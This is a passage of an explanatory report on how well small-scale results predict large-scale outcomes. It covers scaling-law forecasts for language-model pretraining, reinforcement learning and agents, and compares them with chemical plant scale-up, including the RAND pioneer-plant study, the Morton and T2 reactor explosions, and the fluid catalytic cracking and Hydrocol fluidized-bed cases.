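A formula that allows for a break doesn't show where one will occur. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit addition, using training sets of different sizes and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed data for training sets of 415 examples or more.

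In the formula with c₁ = 5, the part of y above a is already 87% below the old trend halfway to the break if the break is gradual (f = 1). If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), it is only 0.05% below, far too little to detect in ordinary training results. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces the single fitted curve with a probability distribution over possible curves. This can represent uncertainty about whether the curve will break later, but when the data show no sign of a break, the forecast depends on how common the researchers assumed breaks to be.

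### Watching for a precursor inside the model

If an ability depends on a mechanism that forms earlier, a developer can watch for that mechanism as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. Induction builds on an attention component that looks at the previous token. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the times at which this component formed and induction appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977. The component formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of training.

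Howe then tried to make the method fail by training models on an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. In ten runs where the models could not develop induction, the component formed anyway and gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that also considered how the components work together gave no false alarms. Howe recorded each prediction before collecting the data, which makes this a stronger test than fitting a rule afterwards. But the warning comes only after training has started, and the method works only if researchers already know the ability's precursor.

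### Abilities that nobody has a test for

None of these methods can forecast an ability that has no test, because each starts with a task someone has chosen. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks language models can do.

The second reaction at T2 was similarly unexpected. It started only above the temperatures the laboratory had tested, so even a perfect fit to those data would not have predicted it. But a chemist can find such a reaction without expecting it, by heating a small sample in a sealed cell. Fine-tuning is perhaps the closest equivalent for a language model, but the developer must choose a task beforehand.

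## Forecasting what training after pretraining adds

Few people use a pretrained model directly. Developers first fine-tune it, train it with reinforcement learning (RL) and teach it to reason at length before it answers. A forecast of the pretraining loss doesn't include the gains from these stages. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, a model description, reports the results of RL on hard competition mathematics, starting from the largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had predicted to within 0.2%. The share of correct answers rose from about 4% to 29% during RL, but some of the gain may be memorisation because training went through the problems 20 times. The result also depended on the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers and isn't used in pretraining. The rewards collapsed at the recipe's default of 1.0, so the run used 0.5.

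Marin made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, most of which got worse on at least some benchmarks. The released version has a family tree of 14 models. All the versions started from the same pretrained model, so a forecast of that model's loss could not have distinguished between them.

Developers have also increased the compute they use for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on RL for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1. At that scale, developers need to forecast the RL run itself.

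### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a way to forecast what training after pretraining adds. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 48 mathematics problems 16 times each at every training step. A program checked the final answers, and training made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely. When all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from it. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average share of correct answers (the pass rate) on 1,000 problems held out of training.

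They fitted this curve to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. The eventual gain is therefore A − R₀. M is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000, leaving out the erratic first 1,500, gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and later measurements followed the curve closely. Another curve, fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, stayed accurate up to 45,000.

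These tests were easier than they sound because little improvement remained to be forecast. The published constants for the largest run (M = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if its pass rate had started at zero, doubling the compute would have added only 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as good. For Scout, the same calculation gives a rise of at most 6 points. Both runs stayed stable and levelled off where the curve predicted, but they are weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the steep part of the climb.

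### What moves the ceiling

Several choices changed the fitted ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Room for answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| 2,048 answers per batch instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |

The precision mattered because one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and small differences between the probabilities they calculate distort the learning. Replacing the loss function of DAPO, a popular RL method, also raised the ceiling substantially. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or rescale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model improved.

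This division depends on the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every variant had about the same ceiling, within the 2 points they allow for chance, including those with the old loss function and the less precise arithmetic. On Scout, the more precise arithmetic helped again. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of a choice in one recipe and add it to the forecast for another.

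A training setup with a higher ceiling can also take a long time to overtake one with a lower ceiling. The model made half its gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours with small batches and about 10,900 with large ones. If the pass rate before RL was between 0 and 40%, the fitted curves cross at roughly 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared scores after 16,000 GPU-hours would choose small batches, which is the wrong choice for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

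### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Long before the midpoint, when C is much smaller than M, the formula reduces to

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/M)ᴮ

Early measurements then determine only the combination (A − R₀)/Mᴮ, so a run with twice as much to gain and a later midpoint can look almost the same at first. The table shows two invented runs that both start at 30%, with B = 1.7.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 90%, midpoint 15,000 |
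|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| 2,000 | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| 16,000 | 50.7% | 61.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.4% | 87.7% |

After 4,000 GPU-hours, the runs are half a point apart, a gap that random variation could easily hide. They finish 28 points apart.

The choice of formula also affects the forecast. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%, while the real curve levelled off near 65%. Their S-shaped formula gave 64.5% with either starting point, which is a good reason to prefer it. But both fits included data from far beyond the curve's midpoint, and a developer who stops before the midpoint can't count on the same accuracy. The engineer who measured stirring power only in thick syrup had a similar problem.

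### Rival curves

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a straight line rather than a curve with a ceiling, because most of its RL runs stopped well before levelling off. On this line, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. The experiments used chess, where pretraining and RL take little enough compute to repeat in many combinations. The researchers pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, then trained them with RL on puzzles.

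The pretraining loss predicted the height of each line. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score had a magnitude of 0.99 at the highest level of RL compute, compared with 0.93 at the lowest. The slope depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens. If this holds for language, a developer could forecast the pretraining loss and then use it to predict the score after RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics, but all 14 of its checkpoints came from one pretraining run. The chess forecasts also used measured losses, so their accuracy doesn't reflect error from forecasting the loss.

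Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law to the share of wrong answers, so each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. They used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn, and the prediction matched closely. The curve for a single run can't provide a forecast like this for a larger model. But the law sets no ceiling on accuracy below 100%, and a power law fitted without enough data from the flat part of the curve misled Khatri's team. The gains hardly carried over to code and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

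In an independent comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to choose a formula in advance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and the straight line to the first 200 steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

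The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Adding a tenth more problems, of a different kind, made the other copy level off, so the S-shaped curve predicted its results better and the straight line was increasingly too optimistic. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable with either training set, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a higher score on one attempt often came with a lower chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024. Anyone forecasting RL gains therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets.

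### What other developers have reached

A developer with no RL curve can use the scores of released models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 checkpoints on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of post-trained models should score below at a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

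Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore adds the most to reasoning and instruction following, where a forecast of the pretrained model is least useful.

To test whether the boundaries last, the researchers fitted them to one period and checked them against the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This check doesn't detect a boundary that is too high, because one far above every model would cover 100% and so miss the target by only 2 points. On a measure that penalises boundaries that are too high, the S-shaped curve had about a fifth less error than a fixed score that ignored compute. The boundaries also held for most of the 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, with mathematics the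 main exception.

In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ operations, so the 54% given above is probably far too low for current methods. On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52% in the same fit. Some of the rise may come from developers training small models on more text, which raises compute without changing the parameter count.

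Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary on later models, but only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they did not test forecasts at larger scales. The boundary also leaves out compute spent on RL, and it describes what the best 2% of models achieved, which a particular developer may not match.

### Predicting the end of a mid-training run

Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. The developer continues next-token training on a more specialised mixture of text, such as one with more mathematics. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tests whether the early part of such a run can predict its final loss on mathematical text. It fits

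L(τ) = F + A × g(τ)

where τ is the fraction of the run completed and g is a falling curve that reaches zero at the end, so that F is the forecast of the final loss. The project tries four shapes for g. One flattens quickly, two have longer tails, and one has a shoulder before it drops.

These shapes can agree on the early points and still predict different final results, like the two invented RL runs. The project's charts show which shape had the lowest error at each model size and stage of the run, but a developer has to choose a shape before seeing the final result.

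The project also extrapolates across model sizes. For each combination of mixture and learning rate, it fits a curve with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models pretrained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It then checks the curve at 10²¹ and 10²² operations, about 3 and 33 times the largest amount used in the fit.

A follow-up, *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)*, found that some of the test text nearly duplicated documents in the training data. Memorising those documents lowered the loss, which made the fitted curve fall too steeply at large compute. The follow-up repeated the fit after removing the near-duplicates at three levels of strictness. A forecast on the original text could match the measured loss well and still overstate how much the larger model had improved at mathematics.

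### Agents that work over many steps

There is less evidence for agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. Khatri and colleagues left RL for agents to future work. The largest study of forecasts for trained agents is Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), by Szot, Abnar and colleagues. They generated 64 simulated apps, such as shops and music players, and 458,752 tasks in which an agent has to find and use the right functions. After each attempt, a program checks whether the app's database is in the right state.

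The team trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of these tasks and tested them on other benchmarks. Their formula accounts for the variety of apps, tasks and databases as well as the amount of training. They fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, some of which used 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The average error on those excluded runs was 0.029 on a normalised score, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The simpler formula does not capture how new apps and databases become more valuable than new tasks as the dataset grows.

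These agents learned by imitating successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Szot and colleagues considered RL, in which an agent learns from its own attempts, too expensive to repeat for every setting. Their result therefore supports forecasts of fine-tuning, but agents trained with RL may improve along a different curve.

Other work forecasts what an agent gains from more time instead of more training. *AIRA_2* (2026) predicts an AI research agent's score from its running time and the number of copies working in parallel. The formula is built on the assumption that the score approaches 100% as either grows without limit, which would be false if the agent couldn't do one of the tasks at all.

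*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that raw scores on open-ended tasks are a poor basis for scaling laws because a one-point gain means different things at different parts of the scale. It instead uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. If one agent makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from that agent, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times the compute would have done better if it had restarted several times and kept the best result.

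*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also used Elo ratings, for agents trained to play computer games. The agents' average game scores rose too unevenly to extrapolate, but their Elo ratings followed a straight line that predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. The agents weren't language models, so the result is only weak evidence of what might work for language models.

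### How far the forecasts reach

The table compares these tests with Marin's forecast of pretraining loss.

| Forecast | Data for the fit | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, largest Delphi model | smaller models | about 300 |
| Mid-training loss, Delphi | smaller models | about 3 and 33 |
| Fine-tuned agents, Szot and colleagues | runs with less compute | up to 16 |
| RL on Scout, Khatri and colleagues | start of the same run | 2.8 |
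| RL on the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues | start of the same run | 2 |
| RL on mathematics and code, Cheng and colleagues | start of the same run | nearly 2 |

Comparing the factors alone understates the gap between pretraining and RL, because Marin could make its forecast before starting the large run, while a developer using the RL curves has to complete between a third and a half of the run first. The forecast by Tan and colleagues for the 72-billion-parameter model did not require part of that model's run, but the model was only 2.25 times as large as the biggest in the fit.

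Developers may be able to extrapolate reasoning scores further if they repeat the small runs with different random seeds and average the results. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted how well pretrained Delphi models solve problems when given part of the solution as a hint. Its largest error was 6.6 points, in a forecast from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. These forecasts averaged several runs at each size. With only the original run at each size, the average error across its forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

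## How full-size chemical plants have compared with their pilots

The forecasts of training runs described so far come from a few developers over a few years, but chemical companies have been building large plants from small trials for much longer. In the late 1970s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, measured the results of a sample of these plants. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) reports that about half of them missed their production goals.

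### Output against design capacity

The US Department of Energy paid for the study to learn how far it could trust the figures for proposed synthetic-fuel plants. Too few such plants existed for statistical analysis, so Merrow and colleagues asked 34 chemical, oil, minerals and engineering companies for data on similar plants in the United States and Canada. They collected more than 400 items of information on each of 44 plants, which had cost a total of $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars.

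Performance was measured as a plant's average output in the second half of its first year, as a percentage of its design capacity. Leaving out the first six months allows for normal startup problems. Companies usually assume in their financial plans that a plant will produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity.

The 43 plants with usable production records averaged 72% of their design capacity. Twenty-two fell short of 85%, and about ten produced half their design capacity or less. Waiting longer would probably not have helped much, since Merrow and colleagues write that a plant that still works badly after a year rarely improves without expensive rebuilding. Companies later lowered the official capacity of many of the worst plants, and most of those companies reported losing money on them.

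A shortfall of this size can ruin a project. Merrow and colleagues calculate the oil price at which a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale-oil plant would earn a 15% return. The price is less than $40 a barrel if the plant runs at 85% of design capacity, but more than $60 if it runs at 50%. A plant that ran at 30% for its first three years and at 90% after that would still need more than $50.

These figures measure the error of pilot plants only indirectly, because the designers' expectations drew on theory and earlier plants as well as pilot data, and some companies deliberately install oversized equipment. Merrow and colleagues also asked for plants with some technical change, so the sample leans towards innovative plants, and half is too high an estimate of how often ordinary plants fall short. The 72% isn't comparable to the 0.2% error in Marin's loss forecast for Delphi either, because a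 plant produces its design output only if every part works. A closer comparison is with whether a training run finishes and yields a model as useful as its developer planned.

### What predicted a shortfall

Merrow and colleagues looked for warning signs that a company could have seen before construction. They settled on four, and fitted this formula to the 43 plants:

output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7s + 0.33b − 4.1w − 17.9 (only if the plant processes solids)

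The number of new steps, s, is how many stages of the process use technology no company has used commercially before. The waste score, w, is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had developing the waste handling. A plant counts as processing solids if its main raw material or product is a solid.

The remaining quantity, b, is the percentage of heat and mass balance equations that are based on measurements from an earlier commercial plant rather than calculated from theory. These equations give how much material and energy enters and leaves each step, and engineers use them to choose the size of every pump, pipe and heater.

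The formula gives 75% for a plant that processes liquids, with two new steps, half its balance measured and a waste score of 2. It gives 49% for one that processes solids, with the same number of new steps and the same waste score but only a quarter of its balance measured.

The number of new steps predicted output better than either the share of the budget spent on new technology or the share of all steps that were new. Merrow and colleagues explain that each step in a continuous plant feeds the next, so one failed step can stop the whole plant, however little that step cost. If each new step worked 90% of the time and failed independently of the others, a plant with two new steps would run 81% of the time and a plant with four would run 66%. Proven steps seldom failed. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and counting the total number of steps did not improve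 the prediction.

The strength of the balance variable surprised Merrow and colleagues. They suspect it reflects where the new steps are in the plant. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers know from experience what will flow through the first nine, but if the first is new, they have to guess its output, and an error there changes the flows through every later step.

The formula explains about 90% of the variation in output, and its predictions were within 10 percentage points for 32 of the 43 plants. But Merrow and colleagues chose the four variables from more than two dozen candidates and measured the accuracy on the same plants, so the formula would probably do worse on new ones. Any scaling law that developers fit after seeing the result has the same weakness. The engineers who scored the waste problems also knew by then how their plants had turned out. For a plant with no new steps,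 no waste trouble and a fully measured balance, the formula gives 119% of design capacity, so it is unreliable at the edges of the data. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit the formula to their own plants.

Output relative to design was almost uncorrelated with a plant's capacity (0.09) or its cost (0.07). That doesn't mean that companies can safely take large steps in scale, because capacity isn't the same as the extrapolation factor. A huge plant may be only slightly larger than another plant it copies, and a small one may be a thousand times the size of its pilot. The result does suggest that a company can judge its risk better from what is new in a plant than from the plant's size.

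By analogy, a developer might count the untested components in a training recipe. Marin did something similar when it favoured features that had already worked in its earlier large runs. The count would be harder to interpret than one for a chemical plant, because a plant has separate steps with measurable flows between them, while a new optimizer affects every layer of a network throughout training.

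### Why solids cause trouble

The 15 plants that processed solids did far worse than the 28 that processed only liquids and gases. Only two of the 15 reached 85% of design capacity. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the differences between the two groups.

| | Solids plants | Liquid and gas plants | Effect on output by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 49% | 84% | |
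| New steps | 1.86 | 1.64 | −2 points |
| Share of balance measured | 26% | 69% | −14 points |
| Waste score | 2.4 | 1.8 | −2 points |
| Solids as such | | | −18 points |

Solids plants were only slightly more innovative than liquid and gas plants, so novelty explains very little of the gap. Engineers also knew much less about the materials that would flow through solids plants, but half the gap remains after allowing for that. Merrow and colleagues suspect that theory and instruments for solids are much more primitive than those for liquids and gases, which makes it hard to apply experience from one plant to another.

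In a follow-up study, *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, Merrow (1986) traced the main problems to physical and mechanical difficulties rather than to chemistry. Materials jammed, and they wore away or corroded the equipment. Waste was especially troublesome. A laboratory test of the reaction therefore misses most of the problems.

One reason is that a powder can behave differently in a large container. *How to avoid building a full-scale pilot plant*, an article on solids handling, attributes many failures to higher pressures between particles at full scale and to unexpected changes in temperature. In a tall bin, friction with the walls carries most of the powder's weight, so the pressure near the bottom depends mainly on the bin's width. For a typical powder, that pressure might be about 2 kilopascals in a bin 30 centimetres wide and 20 kilopascals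 in a bin 3 metres wide. Many powders stick together more strongly after being pressed, so a powder that pours freely out of the pilot's bin may form a solid arch over the outlet of the full-size bin and stop the plant.

An engineer can also discover this without a larger pilot, by pressing a small sample to 20 kilopascals and measuring how strong it becomes. This reproduces the one full-scale condition that matters. The article recommends testing powders under full-scale conditions like this. Heating a few grams of T2's mixture in a sealed cell is the same kind of test.

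Variable raw materials add to the difficulty. Plants that make fuel from wood or straw, for example, receive loads that differ in moisture, particle size and grit, while a pilot often runs on one carefully prepared batch. In the RAND data, however, trouble characterising the raw material correlated only weakly with output (−0.28), and a correlation that size could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

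RAND's plants are now about half a century old, and there is little newer evidence. *Rand Reports on the performance of plants that handle bulk solids* (Bates, 2022) repeats the conclusion that such plants take much longer to start up than plants for liquids and gases and seldom become as efficient, but it summarises two earlier surveys. *Question & Answer* (2018), the abstract of an invited conference talk, states that not enough had changed in more than 30 years because a lack of basic understanding forces companies to rely on trial and error. This is an expert's judgement and is not based on a new survey.

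### Lost cooling at Morton and T2

The RAND formula shows which plants are at risk, but accident reports better show how a process that worked well in a small vessel can fail in a larger one, even when the increase in size is small. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes an April 1998 explosion that injured nine people at a Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey. Morton had recently moved the process from a 1,000-gallon reactor to a 2,000-gallon one (about 3.8 to 7.6 cubic metres).

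Morton made a yellow fuel dye by heating two liquids together. The reaction gives off heat. It starts slowly at 38°C, and the operators ran it at up to about 150°C. At 195°C the dye begins to break down, which releases more heat and large amounts of gas.

Morton's researchers in England knew about both reactions by 1988. They controlled the first by adding one ingredient in four portions and letting each react before adding the next. In 1989 they recommended testing the worst case further and providing an emergency supply of cooling water, but the company did neither. Staff in Paterson also changed the procedure so that all the ingredients went into the vessel at the start, which reduced workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient but removed the control that adding in portions had provided.

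Morton made six pilot batches of 80 to 425 gallons by the new procedure, and all of them stayed within the temperature limits. Staff at the Paterson plant relied on this success and did not calculate whether a production reactor could remove the heat if something went wrong. In 1995, the company's hazard review team recorded the consequences of a runaway reaction as "Not Applicable." Its members hadn't seen the English research.

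By then, production batches had overheated several times. In 1996 Morton moved to the larger reactor and made each batch about 9% bigger. Together, the changes left about 10% less cooling surface per gallon. The temperature rose out of control in five of the 25 batches before the change and three of the six after it. During batch 28, an operator wrote "cooling water of no use" on the batch sheet, and batch 32 exploded a year later.

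With so few batches, the increase alone is weak evidence. If the change had made no difference, at least three of the eight overheated batches would have fallen among the last six by chance about 16% of the time. But Morton had a physical reason to expect trouble. With cooling water at 20°C, a mixture that warms from 150°C to 160°C loses only about 8% more heat through the wall, while a typical reaction roughly doubles its rate. Near the point where heating overtakes cooling, losing even 10% of the cooling surface can matter.

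The larger reactor was one of several causes. On the day of the explosion, the operators started with a warmer mixture than usual, left the steam heating on too long and turned on the cooling too late. The written procedure required heating to start between 40 and 42°C, but operators usually started at whatever temperature the mixture was. The procedure also didn't make clear how much steam to use or when to start the cooling. Operators had recovered from similar variations before, but the reduced cooling left them less time to do it again.

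Morton had also sized its rupture disks, which burst to release excess pressure, for a fire outside the vessel rather than a runaway reaction inside it. The disk on this reactor had an opening of 28 square inches, and the company later calculated that venting the runaway reaction would have required 116.

T2 made a similar mistake with its fuel additive. It chose a rupture disk to handle the hydrogen the process gives off normally, and set it to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that once the second, more violent reaction had begun, a disk with that setting could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. In the Board's tests, the pressure rose at 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute. A disk set at 75 would probably have opened during the first reaction and let enough hot liquid boil off to prevent the second.

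T2 never obtained the essential information, which Morton had but failed to pass on. T2's owners had no experience with reactive processes and took the chemistry from patents, which describe how to make a substance but generally not what can go wrong. One of the company's consultants advised a formal study of the hazards during scale-up, but the Board found no evidence that T2 did one.

T2's cooling system also had no backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. This kind of weakness is hard to find by running the process, because successful batches show only that the process works when the cooling does. T2 made 133 batches at the increased size before the one that exploded. If each batch had carried an independent 2.2% risk of explosion, T2 would still have had about a one in 20 chance of completing 133 batches without one. At T2's final rate of three batches a week,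 that risk would mean an explosion about every 15 weeks.

### Catalytic cracking and Hydrocol

In the 1940s, American companies scaled up two processes that used fluidized-bed reactors, in which gas flows up through a powder fast enough to make the powder move like a liquid. The powder was a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. One process became a mainstay of oil refining, and the other lost money until its owners shut it down.

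#### The success

Cracking breaks heavy oil into petrol. It also leaves carbon on the catalyst, which soon stops working unless the carbon is burned off. A commercial process had existed since 1937, but its catalyst stayed in fixed beds that operators regularly had to take out of service to clean. With a war coming, the United States wanted far more aviation fuel than such plants could supply.

Engineers at Standard Oil Development, now part of Exxon, tried to blow powdered catalyst through long tubes and ran into mechanical problems. Warren Lewis and Edwin Gilliland at MIT then showed experimentally that powder could circulate stably around a loop of fluidized beds and pipes. The engineers built a large pilot plant to test such a loop and found that it needed a standpipe, a vertical pipe full of descending catalyst, to run smoothly. According to *Fluidization Engineering* (Kunii and Levenspiel,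 1991), the first commercial unit started up in Baton Rouge in 1942, less than two years after the pilot had confirmed the principle. It could process 13,000 barrels of oil a day and ran remarkably smoothly.

The chemistry was already in commercial use, so the main uncertainty was whether the powder would circulate, and the pilot was big enough to test that. The circulating catalyst also solved the cooling problem that Morton and T2 failed to solve. It carries heat from the vessel where the carbon burns to the vessel where the oil cracks. The amount of heat it can carry depends on how fast the catalyst flows rather than on the area of a wall, and engineers can increase that flow along with the volume of the plant. Kunii and Levenspiel write that heat seldom limits the scale-up of fluidized beds, while temperature control does limit the size of fixed beds.

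The developers also had help from engineers at M.W. Kellogg and Standard Oil of Indiana, who worked with them on dust collection, erosion and instruments. They kept changing the design. The first version overloaded the dust collectors, so they soon replaced it, and companies built more than 30 units of the new type during the war. Later units processed about 100,000 barrels a day. Much of this effort was funded because the war made it urgent, and a company working alone on an ordinary budget might not have succeeded so quickly.

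#### The failure

Hydrocol was meant to make petrol from natural gas, which was then cheap. The process turned the gas into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then combined these into liquid fuel over an iron catalyst in a fluidized bed. Gas Age's *Gasoline From Natural Gas* (1946) reported plans for a $14 million plant near Brownsville, Texas, that would turn 60 million cubic feet of gas a day into 5,900 barrels of petrol and 1,100 barrels of diesel and other oils.

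That was about 58 times the output of the pilot plant, which the Texas Company (later Texaco) ran at Montebello, California, at 120 barrels a day. Foster (1948), in *Texaco Now Licensing Process for Synthetic Fuel Production*, wrote that the country had enough natural gas for 50 Hydrocol plants, and the Texas Company was offering licences before the Brownsville plant was finished.

The process had converted almost 90% of the gas in the laboratory. Kunii and Levenspiel report that the commercial reactors converted far less, at a level more typical of catalytic cracking. The operators struggled with modifications for years while the price of natural gas rose, and the plant closed in 1957.

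Bubbles are the most likely cause. Gas beyond the amount required to keep the powder fluid rises through the bed in bubbles, and the gas inside them touches little of the catalyst. The walls of a narrow laboratory tube limit the size of the bubbles, but in a wide, deep bed the bubbles can merge, grow and rise faster, so more of the gas gets through without reacting.

Whether this matters depends on how complete the reaction has to be. The table assumes that some of the gas misses the catalyst and that the rest reacts at a rate proportional to how much of it remains. In each column, there is just enough catalyst to give the figure in the first row when all the gas reaches it.

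| Gas that misses the catalyst | Undemanding process | Demanding process |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% converted | 90% converted |
| 20% | 46% | 76% |
| 40% | 41% | 59% |

The undemanding process loses 9 points at most, which a small change in conditions could make up. The demanding one loses 31, and a better catalyst can't recover them, because no catalyst can convert gas that never reaches it. Seeing fluidized beds succeed at modest conversion could therefore have badly misled a company about how they would perform at 90%. Kunii and Levenspiel likewise warn that poor contact between gas and solids is especially serious when a process needs high conversion.

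Bubbles may not explain the whole shortfall. Texaco's *Carthage Hydrocol, Inc. Brownsville Plant Operations Analysis of Synthesis Reactor Data* (1952) drew on measurements from Montebello and three other sources of test data. It also considered the quality of the gas entering the reactors, its flow rate, and the reliability of the plant's measurements. When several things differ at once, a plant's operators can find it very hard to tell which one caused a shortfall.

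The chemistry could work on a large scale. Kellogg and the South African company Sasol built reactors for a similar process in which the gas moves fast enough to carry the catalyst with it, which keeps large bubbles from forming. Sasol expanded these until it supplied most of South Africa's fuel. Hydrocol's reaction was workable, but its flow pattern changed with size, and the limiting mechanism shifted from the reaction to the contact between gas and catalyst.

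### Impurities that build up in a loop

Some problems depend on time as well as size. Many plants send unreacted material back to the start of the process so that it can react. An impurity that neither reacts nor leaves with the product keeps going around this loop. Operators remove it through a purge, a small part of the returning stream that they continuously draw off.

The impurity accumulates until the purge removes it as fast as the raw material brings it in. If the returning stream is as large as the flow of fresh raw material, and the purge removes 1% of the returning stream, the impurity's concentration in the loop is eventually 100 times that in the raw material. Ten parts per million, which may be harmless, becomes 1,000, which may poison a catalyst or corrode a pipe.

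A pilot that uses each batch of raw material only once would never show this. Even a pilot with a complete loop needs a long trial. If the loop holds ten hours' worth of flow and the purge removes 1% of that flow, the build-up has a time constant of 1,000 hours. The impurity reaches only about 15% of its final level after a week, and about half after a month. An engineer who cannot wait that long can instead add the impurity deliberately, at the level calculated for the full-size plant, and observe the effect.

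In the RAND study, companies that had struggled with impurity build-up during development tended to exceed their construction budgets, but these struggles were only weakly linked to poor output. Companies may often have discovered the problem in time and paid for extra equipment to remove the impurity. The ratings cover only difficulties that engineers knew about, so they exclude build-up that nobody noticed during development.

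### Which plants leave a record

The four cases described here are a poor guide to how often scale-up fails. The reports on T2 and Morton exist because people were hurt and a federal agency investigated. Expensive commercial failures such as Hydrocol are also documented, because investors, partners and former employees have reasons to explain what happened. Even for accidents, the record is thin. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote after the Morton explosion that detailed analyses of causes were available for only a few major incidents involving reactive chemicals.

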